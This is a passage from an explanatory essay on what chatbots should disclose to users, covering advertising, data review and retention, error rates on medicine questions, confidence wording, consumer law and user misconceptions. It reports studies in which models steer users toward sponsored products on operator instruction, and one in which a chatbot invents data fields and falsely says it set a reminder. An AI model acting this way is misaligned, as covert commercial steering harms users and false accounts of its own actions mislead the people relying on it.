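If an agent telephones the man about his health insurance, he can better judge its advice if he knows that it works for an insurer. But he isn't entitled to know everything in its instructions. An agent negotiating a price can reasonably keep its client's limit secret, as a human negotiator would, as long as the people on the other side know whose interests it serves.

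The user's own agent raises a harder problem, because it may serve both the user and its provider. If the man asks an agent to buy a blood pressure monitor, the agent acts for him, but its provider may earn a commission on only some monitors. He may not know about the commission, even if the shop knows the agent is buying for him.

EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. People targeted using personal data must also be able to learn the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but propose it as a better template than identity labels. Their own experiment suggests that naming the sponsor might not be enough. Everyone in the study, including those who saw no notice, had been told that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", and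 it still moved them by 12.6 points. The shift halved only when people also saw what the campaign had instructed the chatbot to do.

A purpose notice is also reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. An inspector needs the system prompt to check a purpose notice, but not to check an identity notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want purpose notices to be binding and open to audit.

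### How chatbots disclose advertising

Advertising gives a company a reason to steer answers, and it became common in chatbots in 2026. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared what companies officially said about their products in May.

| Product | The company's stated position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer, on the free and cheapest plans |
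| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google's AI Overviews | Ads above and below the overview and, in some markets, inside it |
| Meta AI | Conversations may shape the ads people see elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Product listings, in which advertisers can't buy a place |
| Claude | No ads |

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first American tests on 9 February, and by August the ads had reached Britain, Brazil, Japan and several other countries. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, a blog post by the marketing company Evertune, reports a further expansion to 31 European countries. Only logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans see ads. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI picks each ad based on the topic of the conversation and the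 user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not the conversations.

The disclosure is fairly thorough. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, shows a Volkswagen ad from May under an answer about self-driving cars. The ad carries a label, a statement that ads don't influence the answers, and a link to four screens of explanation. But the details keep changing. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026), the word "Sponsored" at the top left of the box became "Ad" on the right in June. In October, Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while the user waits for an answer.

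The rules that matter to the man with the verapamil are those on health. In February OpenAI promised that during the test no ads would appear near sensitive topics such as health. In August, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had begun to accept some health advertisers and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Both statements may be true, because OpenAI could accept a health advertiser without placing its ads beside a question about blood pressure. He would have to follow the trade press to find out. Asking ChatGPT may not help, since AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* (2026) found in February that it gave wrong answers about its own advertising.

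Users can't tell from the label on a separate ad box whether anyone has paid to influence the answer above it. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. This is the most useful sentence in its disclosure, but users have to trust that it is true.

Qiu and Mei explain how someone could check such a claim. They define commercial influence as how much a commercial arrangement changes the probability that a system recommends a product. Suppose Sarah recommends the chain's painkiller in 60% of relevant conversations, but in only 20% without the instruction in its prompt. The influence is then 40 percentage points. A single answer can't reveal this, because some customers would have got the same recommendation anyway. Only someone who can run the system with and without the instruction can measure the influence. An instruction to leave out a rival's product, or to describe it a little less warmly,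 is even harder to notice.

Experiments suggest that steering users within a chatbot's answers works well and that people seldom notice it. In *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants struggled to spot ads inserted into a chatbot's replies. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Among those who talked to a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one. With a search engine that promoted them, 22.4% did, little more than the 20% expected by chance.

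"Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, whereas disclosing the purpose halved the effect in the UK experiment. This may be because the disclosures differed. A "Sponsored" label on a book discloses a payment, but readers may not infer that the chatbot has been told to persuade them to choose that book. The stakes also differed, because someone getting a free book has little reason to resist a suggestion. A purpose notice for Sarah should probably copy the UK wording and state the instruction: "This chatbot has been told to recommend our own products first."

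Some models readily follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models in which most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much after mild encouragement from the operator. The paper's own tests on twelve models found that users could largely avoid this with the right request. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two from OpenAI. Asking for a table of the options helps, as the title suggests, but users have to suspect steering before they will bother to ask.

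Agents can also lose an ad's label before the ad reaches the user. A shopping agent calls outside tools, many of them through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some of these tools return paid listings. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched 101,363 open servers in November and found evidence of advertising on only 579. They checked 6,499 ads for five things that European and American rules call for, including a label, the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five.

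Even if a tool labels an ad, the model receives the label as text and may drop it when summarising the results. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools send the label in a separate field, which the app would show to the user regardless of what the model writes. That seems right, and it would be easy to do now, while few of these tools carry ads.

### Who can read the conversation, and what the company keeps

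A company can also use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training a model or choosing ads. Whether it does so, and who may read the conversation, affects what a sensible person would type. For example, a man who takes HIV medicines should mention them when he asks about interactions with Paxlovid, because it contains ritonavir, a drug also used against HIV. He may leave them out and get a less safe answer if he wrongly fears that his employer could see the chat, or reveal more than he would to a stranger if he wrongly believes that nobody can see it.

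In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He studied what the companies disclosed, not their actual practices. His findings contradict several assumptions a user might reasonably make.

| A user might assume | What Christakis found |
|---|---|
| Only the program reads the chat | All five companies let people review conversations |
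| The company needs permission before it trains on a chat | All five train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out |
| Opting out settles the matter | With at least two services, one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for that whole conversation |
| Deleting a chat removes every copy | Companies can keep reviewed chats for up to three years after deletion, and safety scores for up to seven |

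All five also promise in some form not to sell users' data. Christakis considers these promises genuine, but they still allow contractors to process conversations for the company, and users typically can't find out who the contractors are. With a chatbot like Sarah, both the pharmacy and its supplier may have a copy of the conversation.

Of the five, only Gemini warned users about human reviewers in the interface itself. Users of the others had to find this information in documents that few people open. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

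Users also confuse memory with training. Many chatbots now save notes about a user, such as "takes verapamil", and add the relevant ones to later conversations. These notes are separate from the model, so saving one doesn't change it. Training does change the model, for everyone who uses it afterwards. Memory and training may therefore have separate settings, and turning off one can leave the other on.

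Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought AI memory works, using ChatGPT's as the example. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat window, and started a new chat to clear it. Others thought the model was trained on whatever it remembered, and worried that their private details would become part of it. A few came close to the truth, describing a system that picks out points and stores them separately. Many admitted they didn't know, and one, who does AI research, had never used the feature. The participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly students or graduates, so the general public may well be more confused, though 18 interviews can't show how common each belief is.

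Someone who wrongly believes that a new chat starts from nothing won't think to correct an old note about a drug he no longer takes, and won't expect last month's conversation about debt to influence the ads he sees today. Someone who wrongly believes that every note goes into the model may turn off memory to protect his privacy, losing its benefit while leaving training on. A general statement such as "ChatGPT can remember things" corrects neither belief. A better notice would correct both: "I keep notes from one chat to the next. Turning this off does not stop the company from training on your chats."

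Gemini's warning not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see" is clear but hard to obey, because for many people that data would include the medicines they are asking about. Christakis objects that such warnings shift responsibility onto users while the product still encourages them to confide in it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with no training, no ads, short retention and as little human review as possible, enforced partly by encryption. No consumer chatbot in his study offered this. Companies would lose some data and find abuse harder to investigate, but the notice would be shorter, because a company that can't read a conversation has much less to explain about who reads it.

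## What it can and cannot do, and how often it is wrong

Most chatbots display a warning near the text box such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This is true, but pharmacists and drug databases make mistakes too. The man with the verapamil would see the same warning whether 1 or 30 of every 100 "safe" answers were wrong. If he followed it literally, he would check every answer that mattered to him and gain little by asking the chatbot.

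### The parts of a capability statement

A pharmacy could replace that line with something like this, in which the numbers are invented:

> This chatbot can tell you whether two medicines are safe to take together. We tested it in November 2026, with web search on, using 2,000 questions from our customers. About 3 of every 100 "safe" answers were wrong, and about 20 of every 100 warnings were unnecessary. It can only take into account the medicines you mention. If it says "safe", call us before you take the two medicines together for the first time.

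The notice specifies the task tested, checking two medicines against each other, so a customer with eight prescriptions or a question about a child's dose can see that the figures are for a different task. The notice also gives the test conditions, including the use of web search, because the same model may do worse without it. It is dated, and it gives a separate error rate for each of the two answers a customer might act on, so the customer can see what kind of mistake to expect.

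The last sentence is advice. The pharmacy can justify it by comparing the 3% with the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, which was 2% in the earlier example. A customer who finds it very hard to call might reasonably ignore the advice and still use the figures.

Such a notice requires extensive testing. If the pharmacy checks 150 "safe" answers and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 2%. (When a test finds no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives this upper limit.) To show that the rate of potentially fatal mistakes is below 0.02%, it would need to check about 15,000 answers without finding one. A company that has tested only 50 answers should say that it doesn't know the rate very well.

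### The same score can hide different mistakes

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people classified each question using the dosing rules on the products' labels. The label permitted the dose in 74 cases and ruled it out in 114. The other 42 questions left out something essential or needed a clinician's judgement. For example, nobody can tell whether it is safe to take another 500 mg of paracetamol without knowing when the person took the last dose.

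| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.3% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| Approved a forbidden dose | 48.2% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
| Approved a permitted dose | 87.8% | 77.0% | 51.4% |
| Recognised that it couldn't tell | 9.5% | 69.0% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra had nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved forbidden doses three times as often. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors came from being too cautious. A program that answered "no" to everything would have scored 49.6% and never approved an overdose, so overall accuracy is almost useless as a guide to safety.

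A user needs to know how often a "yes" is wrong, which even the false approval rate doesn't directly measure. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 38 of the permitted doses and 17 of the forbidden ones. Excluding the questions that nobody could answer, 17 of its 55 approvals, or 31%, were wrong.

But half of the test questions were about forbidden doses, and the public may ask about them less often. Suppose only 10 of every 100 real questions concern a forbidden dose, the other 90 concern a permitted one, and the model approves each type at the same rate as in the test. It would then approve about 46 permitted doses and 1.5 forbidden ones, so about 3% of its approvals would be wrong. That error rate is lower than in the test only because the mix of questions is different. The pharmacy therefore has to test its chatbot on its own customers' questions rather than copy a figure from a paper.

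Asking again is not much of a check either, because a model's errors usually recur. When Kousar and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time. Supplying the label's dosing facts made the models more accurate but could also make them overlook missing information. The models had to choose one of three verdicts and explain it in a sentence or two. The standard test didn't give them the label, so a chatbot that looks up the product may do better. The researchers also judged the answers against each label's daily limit for paracetamol, which is lower than the general maximum of 4,000 mg, so some of the "forbidden" doses may have been less dangerous than they sound.

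GPT-5 made both kinds of mistake with drug interactions. Ceylan and colleagues found that it gave 349 alerts with no match in the checking software and missed 25 interactions that the software rated as major. It would be fair to tell patients that GPT-5 "tends to over-warn", but they could wrongly infer that a drug combination is safe whenever it gives no warning.

Headlines about medical chatbots seem to contradict one another partly because the studies count different things:

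- According to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, models answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy.
- BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots in fields prone to misinformation. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* adds that the questions were adversarial, unlike many that real users ask.
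- In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's health product 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.
- HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* covers a Berlin study which found that ChatGPT was too ready to send people to a doctor.

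All four could be right. Advisory Board (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to the emergency test because the researchers had judged single responses, while the product is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. That is a reasonable argument against using 52% as the error rate for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring about the person who describes an emergency in one message and acts on the first reply.

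### Why a model's score is not the user's score

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested whether people do about as well as a model does alone when they can exchange as many messages with it as they like. The study involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

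The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or their own knowledge. Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do, and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

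| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

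People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group would have. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The table shows losses at two points. In roughly a quarter of cases, the model names a relevant condition when tested alone but not in conversation with a user, probably because it didn't receive the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss comes after the model has named a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only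 34% of the suggestions were right. Participants had to choose from these, and 38.7% of their final choices were right, which is only slightly better than the suggestions as a whole.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and GPT-4o advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to hospital. The second message, which The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints, said that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, but a patient may not know that it matters.

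Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well users did with the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard benchmark, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic where its users scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients, but these did better than the human participants, and their results were little help in predicting which scenarios people would find hard. A company therefore has to test its system with real users to know how well they will do with it.

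The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Current models would probably ask better questions. The participants were also paid £2.25 each and only imagined having a headache, so they may have tried less hard than someone who had one. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well people do with chatbots now, but much stronger evidence that a model's score can be far from its users' scores, because both sets of scores came from the same models.

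No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be out. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered chatbots to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two chatbots that followed a structured series of steps did better than one with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and people more often felt prepared. This suggests that chatbot design partly explains the losses in the Oxford study.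 But the Google trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision.

The Oxford results mean that a notice saying a system "identifies the condition in 95% of cases" could be accurate and still badly mislead users. The figure applies when the model has received every relevant symptom in a doctor's words. Users need to know how often the condition is identified when people like them use the system.

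### Confidence, and how the wording changes it

Without an error rate, people tend to judge an answer by how it sounds. One of the Oxford participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how well people judge the accuracy of a model's answers. They showed people answers from several models, including GPT-4o, and asked how likely each was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which they could compute from its output but which users normally never see. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

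The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's own probability, using phrases like "I'm not sure" when it was low. People's estimates moved closer to the truth, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. How well this works depends on how accurate the model's probability is, and whether models can estimate their own performance is a separate question.

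The wording of an uncertainty statement affects how much people rely on the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Readers may think "it's not clear" describes the state of medical knowledge and assume the system is still giving the best available view, whereas "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about the system's own answer.

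Some of the same researchers later tested what else in an answer affects reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What the answer included | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
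| An explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links to sources | People relied on it more, though explanations had a larger effect | People relied on it less |

So an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, while links help people catch the wrong ones. Wrong answers were also less persuasive when their explanations contradicted themselves. Kim and colleagues warn that sources can be flawed too, and that people in an earlier study rarely clicked on them. A link to the official Paxlovid label would probably help the man with the verapamil more than three fluent paragraphs on how the liver breaks down drugs, because he could open the label and search for "verapamil".

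### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots add warnings to medical answers far less often than they used to. For *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They searched the answers for statements that the system was not a doctor or that its answer was no substitute for medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpreted medical images, such as X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

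Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026 models, so the trend could have reversed since. But the decline up to 2025 is too large to come from chance differences in phrasing, and it left most answers with only the general line at the bottom of the screen as a reminder.

How much users lost is debatable. "I am not a doctor" is a kind of identity notice, but it doesn't tell users how often the model is wrong. If a model attached it to every answer, including the correct ones, users would learn to skip it. One man in a study of mental-health support, discussed below, compared such advice to the instruction on a packet of painkillers to see a doctor if a headache lasts three days. He estimated that "approximately zero" people follow that instruction.

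A specific caution is more useful than a general disclaimer, and the dosing test gives some reason to think newer models are better at giving one. When a question lacked essential information, GPT-4o-mini said it couldn't tell in only 9.5% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 78.6%. A reply such as "I can't answer until you tell me when you took the last dose" gives the user something to do and appears only when there is a reason for it. It is not the kind of disclaimer that Sharma and colleagues counted. Users have gained if models have been replacing general disclaimers with cautions like this one, but if models have just dropped the disclaimers, users get confident prose with no warning that it may be wrong.

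### Statements that go out of date

A capability statement describes a system as it was on the day of the test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

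At that pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year. METR's tasks are largely software, so this growth is not evidence that chatbots have improved as much at answering questions about medicines. But a description such as "can help with short pieces of code" could be badly wrong within months.

An outdated warning about a system's errors can mislead users as much as an outdated claim about its abilities. In the 2023 study of drug questions, only a quarter of ChatGPT's answers were satisfactory. If a pharmacy still displayed that figure, a customer might ignore a correct warning about verapamil and Paxlovid because they assumed the chatbot was usually wrong. The Oxford study could be misused in the same way. Its finding that people with chatbots do no better than people with search engines was true of three models in 2024, and anyone who repeats it now should include the year.

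Old claims about how well a system performs become false when an update makes it worse at something or the company changes the conditions it runs under. Suppose the pharmacy had advertised a 62% score on dosing questions using GPT-5.4-mini, then switched to GPT-5.6 Terra. The score would have dropped to 55%, and the rate at which the chatbot approved forbidden doses would have dropped from 23% to 15%, so the old notice would have overstated both. Turning off web search to save money could also make every figure in a notice obsolete, even if the model stayed the same.

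The simplest way to fix both errors is to state which version and conditions each figure applies to, and to withdraw the figure automatically when either changes. "We have not yet tested the new version" is accurate, and a customer can act on it by checking more often for a while.

### What the law forbids companies to claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and expects companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed any lawyers. Under the settlement, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a professional.

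The FTC only had to show that the company had no basis for the comparison, not that the chatbot gave bad legal advice. This standard suits AI well because a company can test its system far more easily than a customer can.

Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a 2025 case, the FTC said the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, and that the tool was right just 53% of the time on general text, little better than chance. The accuracy claim was deceptive because Workado advertised the figure without stating the conditions of the test.

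A 2024 settlement in Texas concerned which errors an advertised error rate counts. Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, but almost nobody outside the company could have known which mistakes counted as "severe". The state's attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed that whenever it advertised such a measure, it would explain what the measure meant and how it had calculated it.

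The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, which expressly include its risks, fitness for purpose, expected results and test results. Even a factually correct statement can break the rule if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. Advertising a chatbot to patients as "95% accurate" could well break it if the figure came from a test that involved no patients.

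The directive also forbids leaving out material information, meaning what a consumer needs for a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a service or keep paying for it. Deciding to take a tablet on a chatbot's advice does not obviously count. A company may therefore break the law by not disclosing its chatbot's error rate to someone choosing a subscription, yet break no consumer rule by not disclosing it when the same person later relies on an answer. None of these laws generally requires a company to measure how often its chatbot is wrong, and a company that makes no claims beyond "can make mistakes" is fairly safe.

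Claims to hold a professional licence are easier to police because no chatbot has one, so an inspector doesn't need to measure anything. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using words, in advertising or in the product itself, that imply the system has a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The narrower Tennessee law mentioned earlier, SB 1580, bans AI systems from posing as mental-health professionals. The pharmacy could still call its chatbot Sarah in California, but calling it "Sarah, your online pharmacist" would risk violating AB 489.

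A chatbot might score higher than a pharmacist on the profession's exams, and the company could truthfully report that, but the chatbot would still have no licence that could be revoked. The bans don't stop a chatbot from sounding like a doctor without claiming to be one, and the experiments on wording suggest that sounding like one has considerable influence.

### What it will refuse to do

A system's limits include things it could do but has been trained or instructed not to do. Users often discover these limits only when the system refuses a request. Tang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026) studied what happens when chatbots refuse requests from people who use them for mental-health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

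People had formed their expectations from news stories, friends and guesswork. One reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything. Another thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something. A third felt "kind of betrayed" by a refusal, despite knowing that it came from a machine's safety rules. These people hadn't known the limits of the chatbot's help. An identity notice wouldn't have shown them these limits, and neither would an error rate, because the chatbot hadn't made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

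Both groups wanted the explanation to come first. One user suggested that the chatbot start with "let me explain what I can and can't do" and a little about how it works, and was willing to force people to go through it. A therapist said she has to tell every patient at the start that she must act if she believes they may kill themselves. A chatbot's provider could likewise tell users what happens when someone mentions suicide, including whether the conversation will change or stop and whether a person may read it. Another professional wanted something like the list of side effects on a medicine label, with signs that the tool had stopped helping or begun to do harm.

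Only a few people expressed these wishes, and the interviewers had already shown them six design ideas, which may have prompted some of the answers. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether an early explanation would have softened the later refusal, but it seems likely to help more than a warning during a crisis, when people are least able to take it in.

Some of the wording that users liked would be inaccurate. When Replika, a companion app, declines a subject, it apologises that it is "still learning how to talk about this topic". One woman found this kinder than a flat refusal, which had made her feel ashamed. But if the company has forbidden the subject, the chatbot isn't learning to discuss it, and a user who believes the message may come back later to try again. "The company that runs me doesn't let me discuss this, and you haven't done anything wrong" would be about as gentle, and she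 could rely on it.

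## How it works: what a non-expert needs to understand

The man with the verapamil seldom knows how often a chatbot's "safe" answers are wrong, so he has to judge an answer by how he thinks the chatbot produced it. Even if he knew the error rate, he should be warier of an answer the chatbot composed from its training than of one it based on the drug's official label. A few facts about how a chatbot works therefore matter to his decision, though far fewer than an engineer would need.

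### What people think happens

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American policy organisation, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of the data, reports what respondents thought an AI does when asked a question. The right-hand column below is inference, because the survey covered beliefs, not decisions.

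| What people thought the AI was doing | Share | What they might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | It can't make anything up |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned (the survey's "correct" answer) | 28% | Its answers are no better than guesses |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Somebody approved this answer |
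| Passing the question to a human, who writes the reply | 6% | A person would notice an emergency |

Random guessing would have put about 25% of people on each of the four answers. Nearly half chose the database, so they clearly weren't guessing at random. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. Using a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people how it works, perhaps because a composed answer looks the same as a retrieved one.

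Only 51% of respondents correctly answered that AI can make things up, and users were slightly less likely to do so than non-users (49% against 52%). But a correct answer seems to have depended on understanding the industry's word "hallucination", which 21% took to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. Some of them may have known that chatbots invent things.

The scoring is also a little harsh on the 45%. By August 2025 several chatbots could search the web, so their users had watched them look things up. "The exact answer" is still wrong, because the model writes its own answer from whatever the search returns. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) describes a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI. One of its cards explains that the model itself can't look anything up, that a browser outside the model can, and that what the model writes doesn't necessarily match what the browser finds.

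### Which mistakes lead to bad decisions

The survey can't show that believing in a database made anyone trust a wrong answer, but interviews come closer. *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research organisation that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly. They often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they took the links as proof that the answer was right and seldom opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". If the man with the verapamil thinks this way, a link to the Paxlovid label will reassure him even when the label contradicts the chatbot's answer.

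Other people misjudge what a particular product can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in which anonymous users discussed Python programming with a free chatbot. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could only receive and return text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier sessions.

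The researchers used LLMs to screen 11,429 conversations for signs that a user expected something the chatbot lacked, then checked the results by hand. After they removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations remained, and 450 of these showed at least one possible misconception. That is 60% of the checked conversations but 4% of the original set. The screening must have missed some misconceptions, and some users may just have been testing the chatbot, so neither figure measures how common such misconceptions are.

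In 221 conversations the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read a web page or use another live internet source. In another 85 the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 the user asked it to run code, and in 62 the user asked for a picture, a plot or a sound. Often the chatbot's reply did the most harm. One user gave the web address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot couldn't open the page, so it invented column names, and when the program crashed it told the user to check the data. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot falsely said it had set one.

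The chatbot said outright that it couldn't do something in only 31% of the 450 conversations. The figure was 63% when people wanted a picture or sound, which is hard to fake in text, and 25% when they wanted it to use the internet. The mistaken belief that it could use the internet also lasted longer. Of the internet addresses from which someone had shown that belief, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while nobody seems to have asked for a picture twice. This may be because an obvious failure corrects the belief, while a plausible invented answer does not. O'Brien and colleagues point out another possibility, that people whose requests visibly failed simply left.

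Many chatbots can now open web pages and run code, so most of these users would be right today. Their mistake was more about that product than about LLMs in general. A lesson on how language models work wouldn't have told them that this one had no web access, but a line beside the text box would have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a standard set of icons or an on-screen "specs sheet", and think that showing which common features are missing may matter more than showing which are present.

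Some misunderstandings make people too wary of an AI system. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. People who had a computer science background or used LLMs heavily treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening. Someone who reacts this way may give up on a useful tool when rephrasing the question would have been enough.

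### Is "guessing the next word" a good description?

The survey's correct answer has considerable merit. An LLM produces its reply by computing likely next fragments of text, one after another. Someone who knows this won't imagine that it looks up answers in a database, and won't be surprised by a made-up reference, because a made-up reference looks much like a real one and can continue a sentence just as easily.

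*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) nevertheless puts "just next-token predictors" first on a list of misleading slogans. (A token is one of those fragments.) Each slogan presents something true as the whole story.

| Slogan | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It just predicts the next word | Models first learn by predicting text | Further training and tools change what the product can do |
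| It gives the average of the internet | It learned from a vast range of text | Blandness comes largely from the company's settings and instructions |
| It copies its training data | It does sometimes reproduce passages | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the model | The product may keep separate notes |
| Its good behaviour is a filter that someone could take off | Some products do add filters | Training for good behaviour alters the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge |
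| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It performs many tasks that take understanding in people | Performance alone doesn't reveal whether there is any experience behind it |

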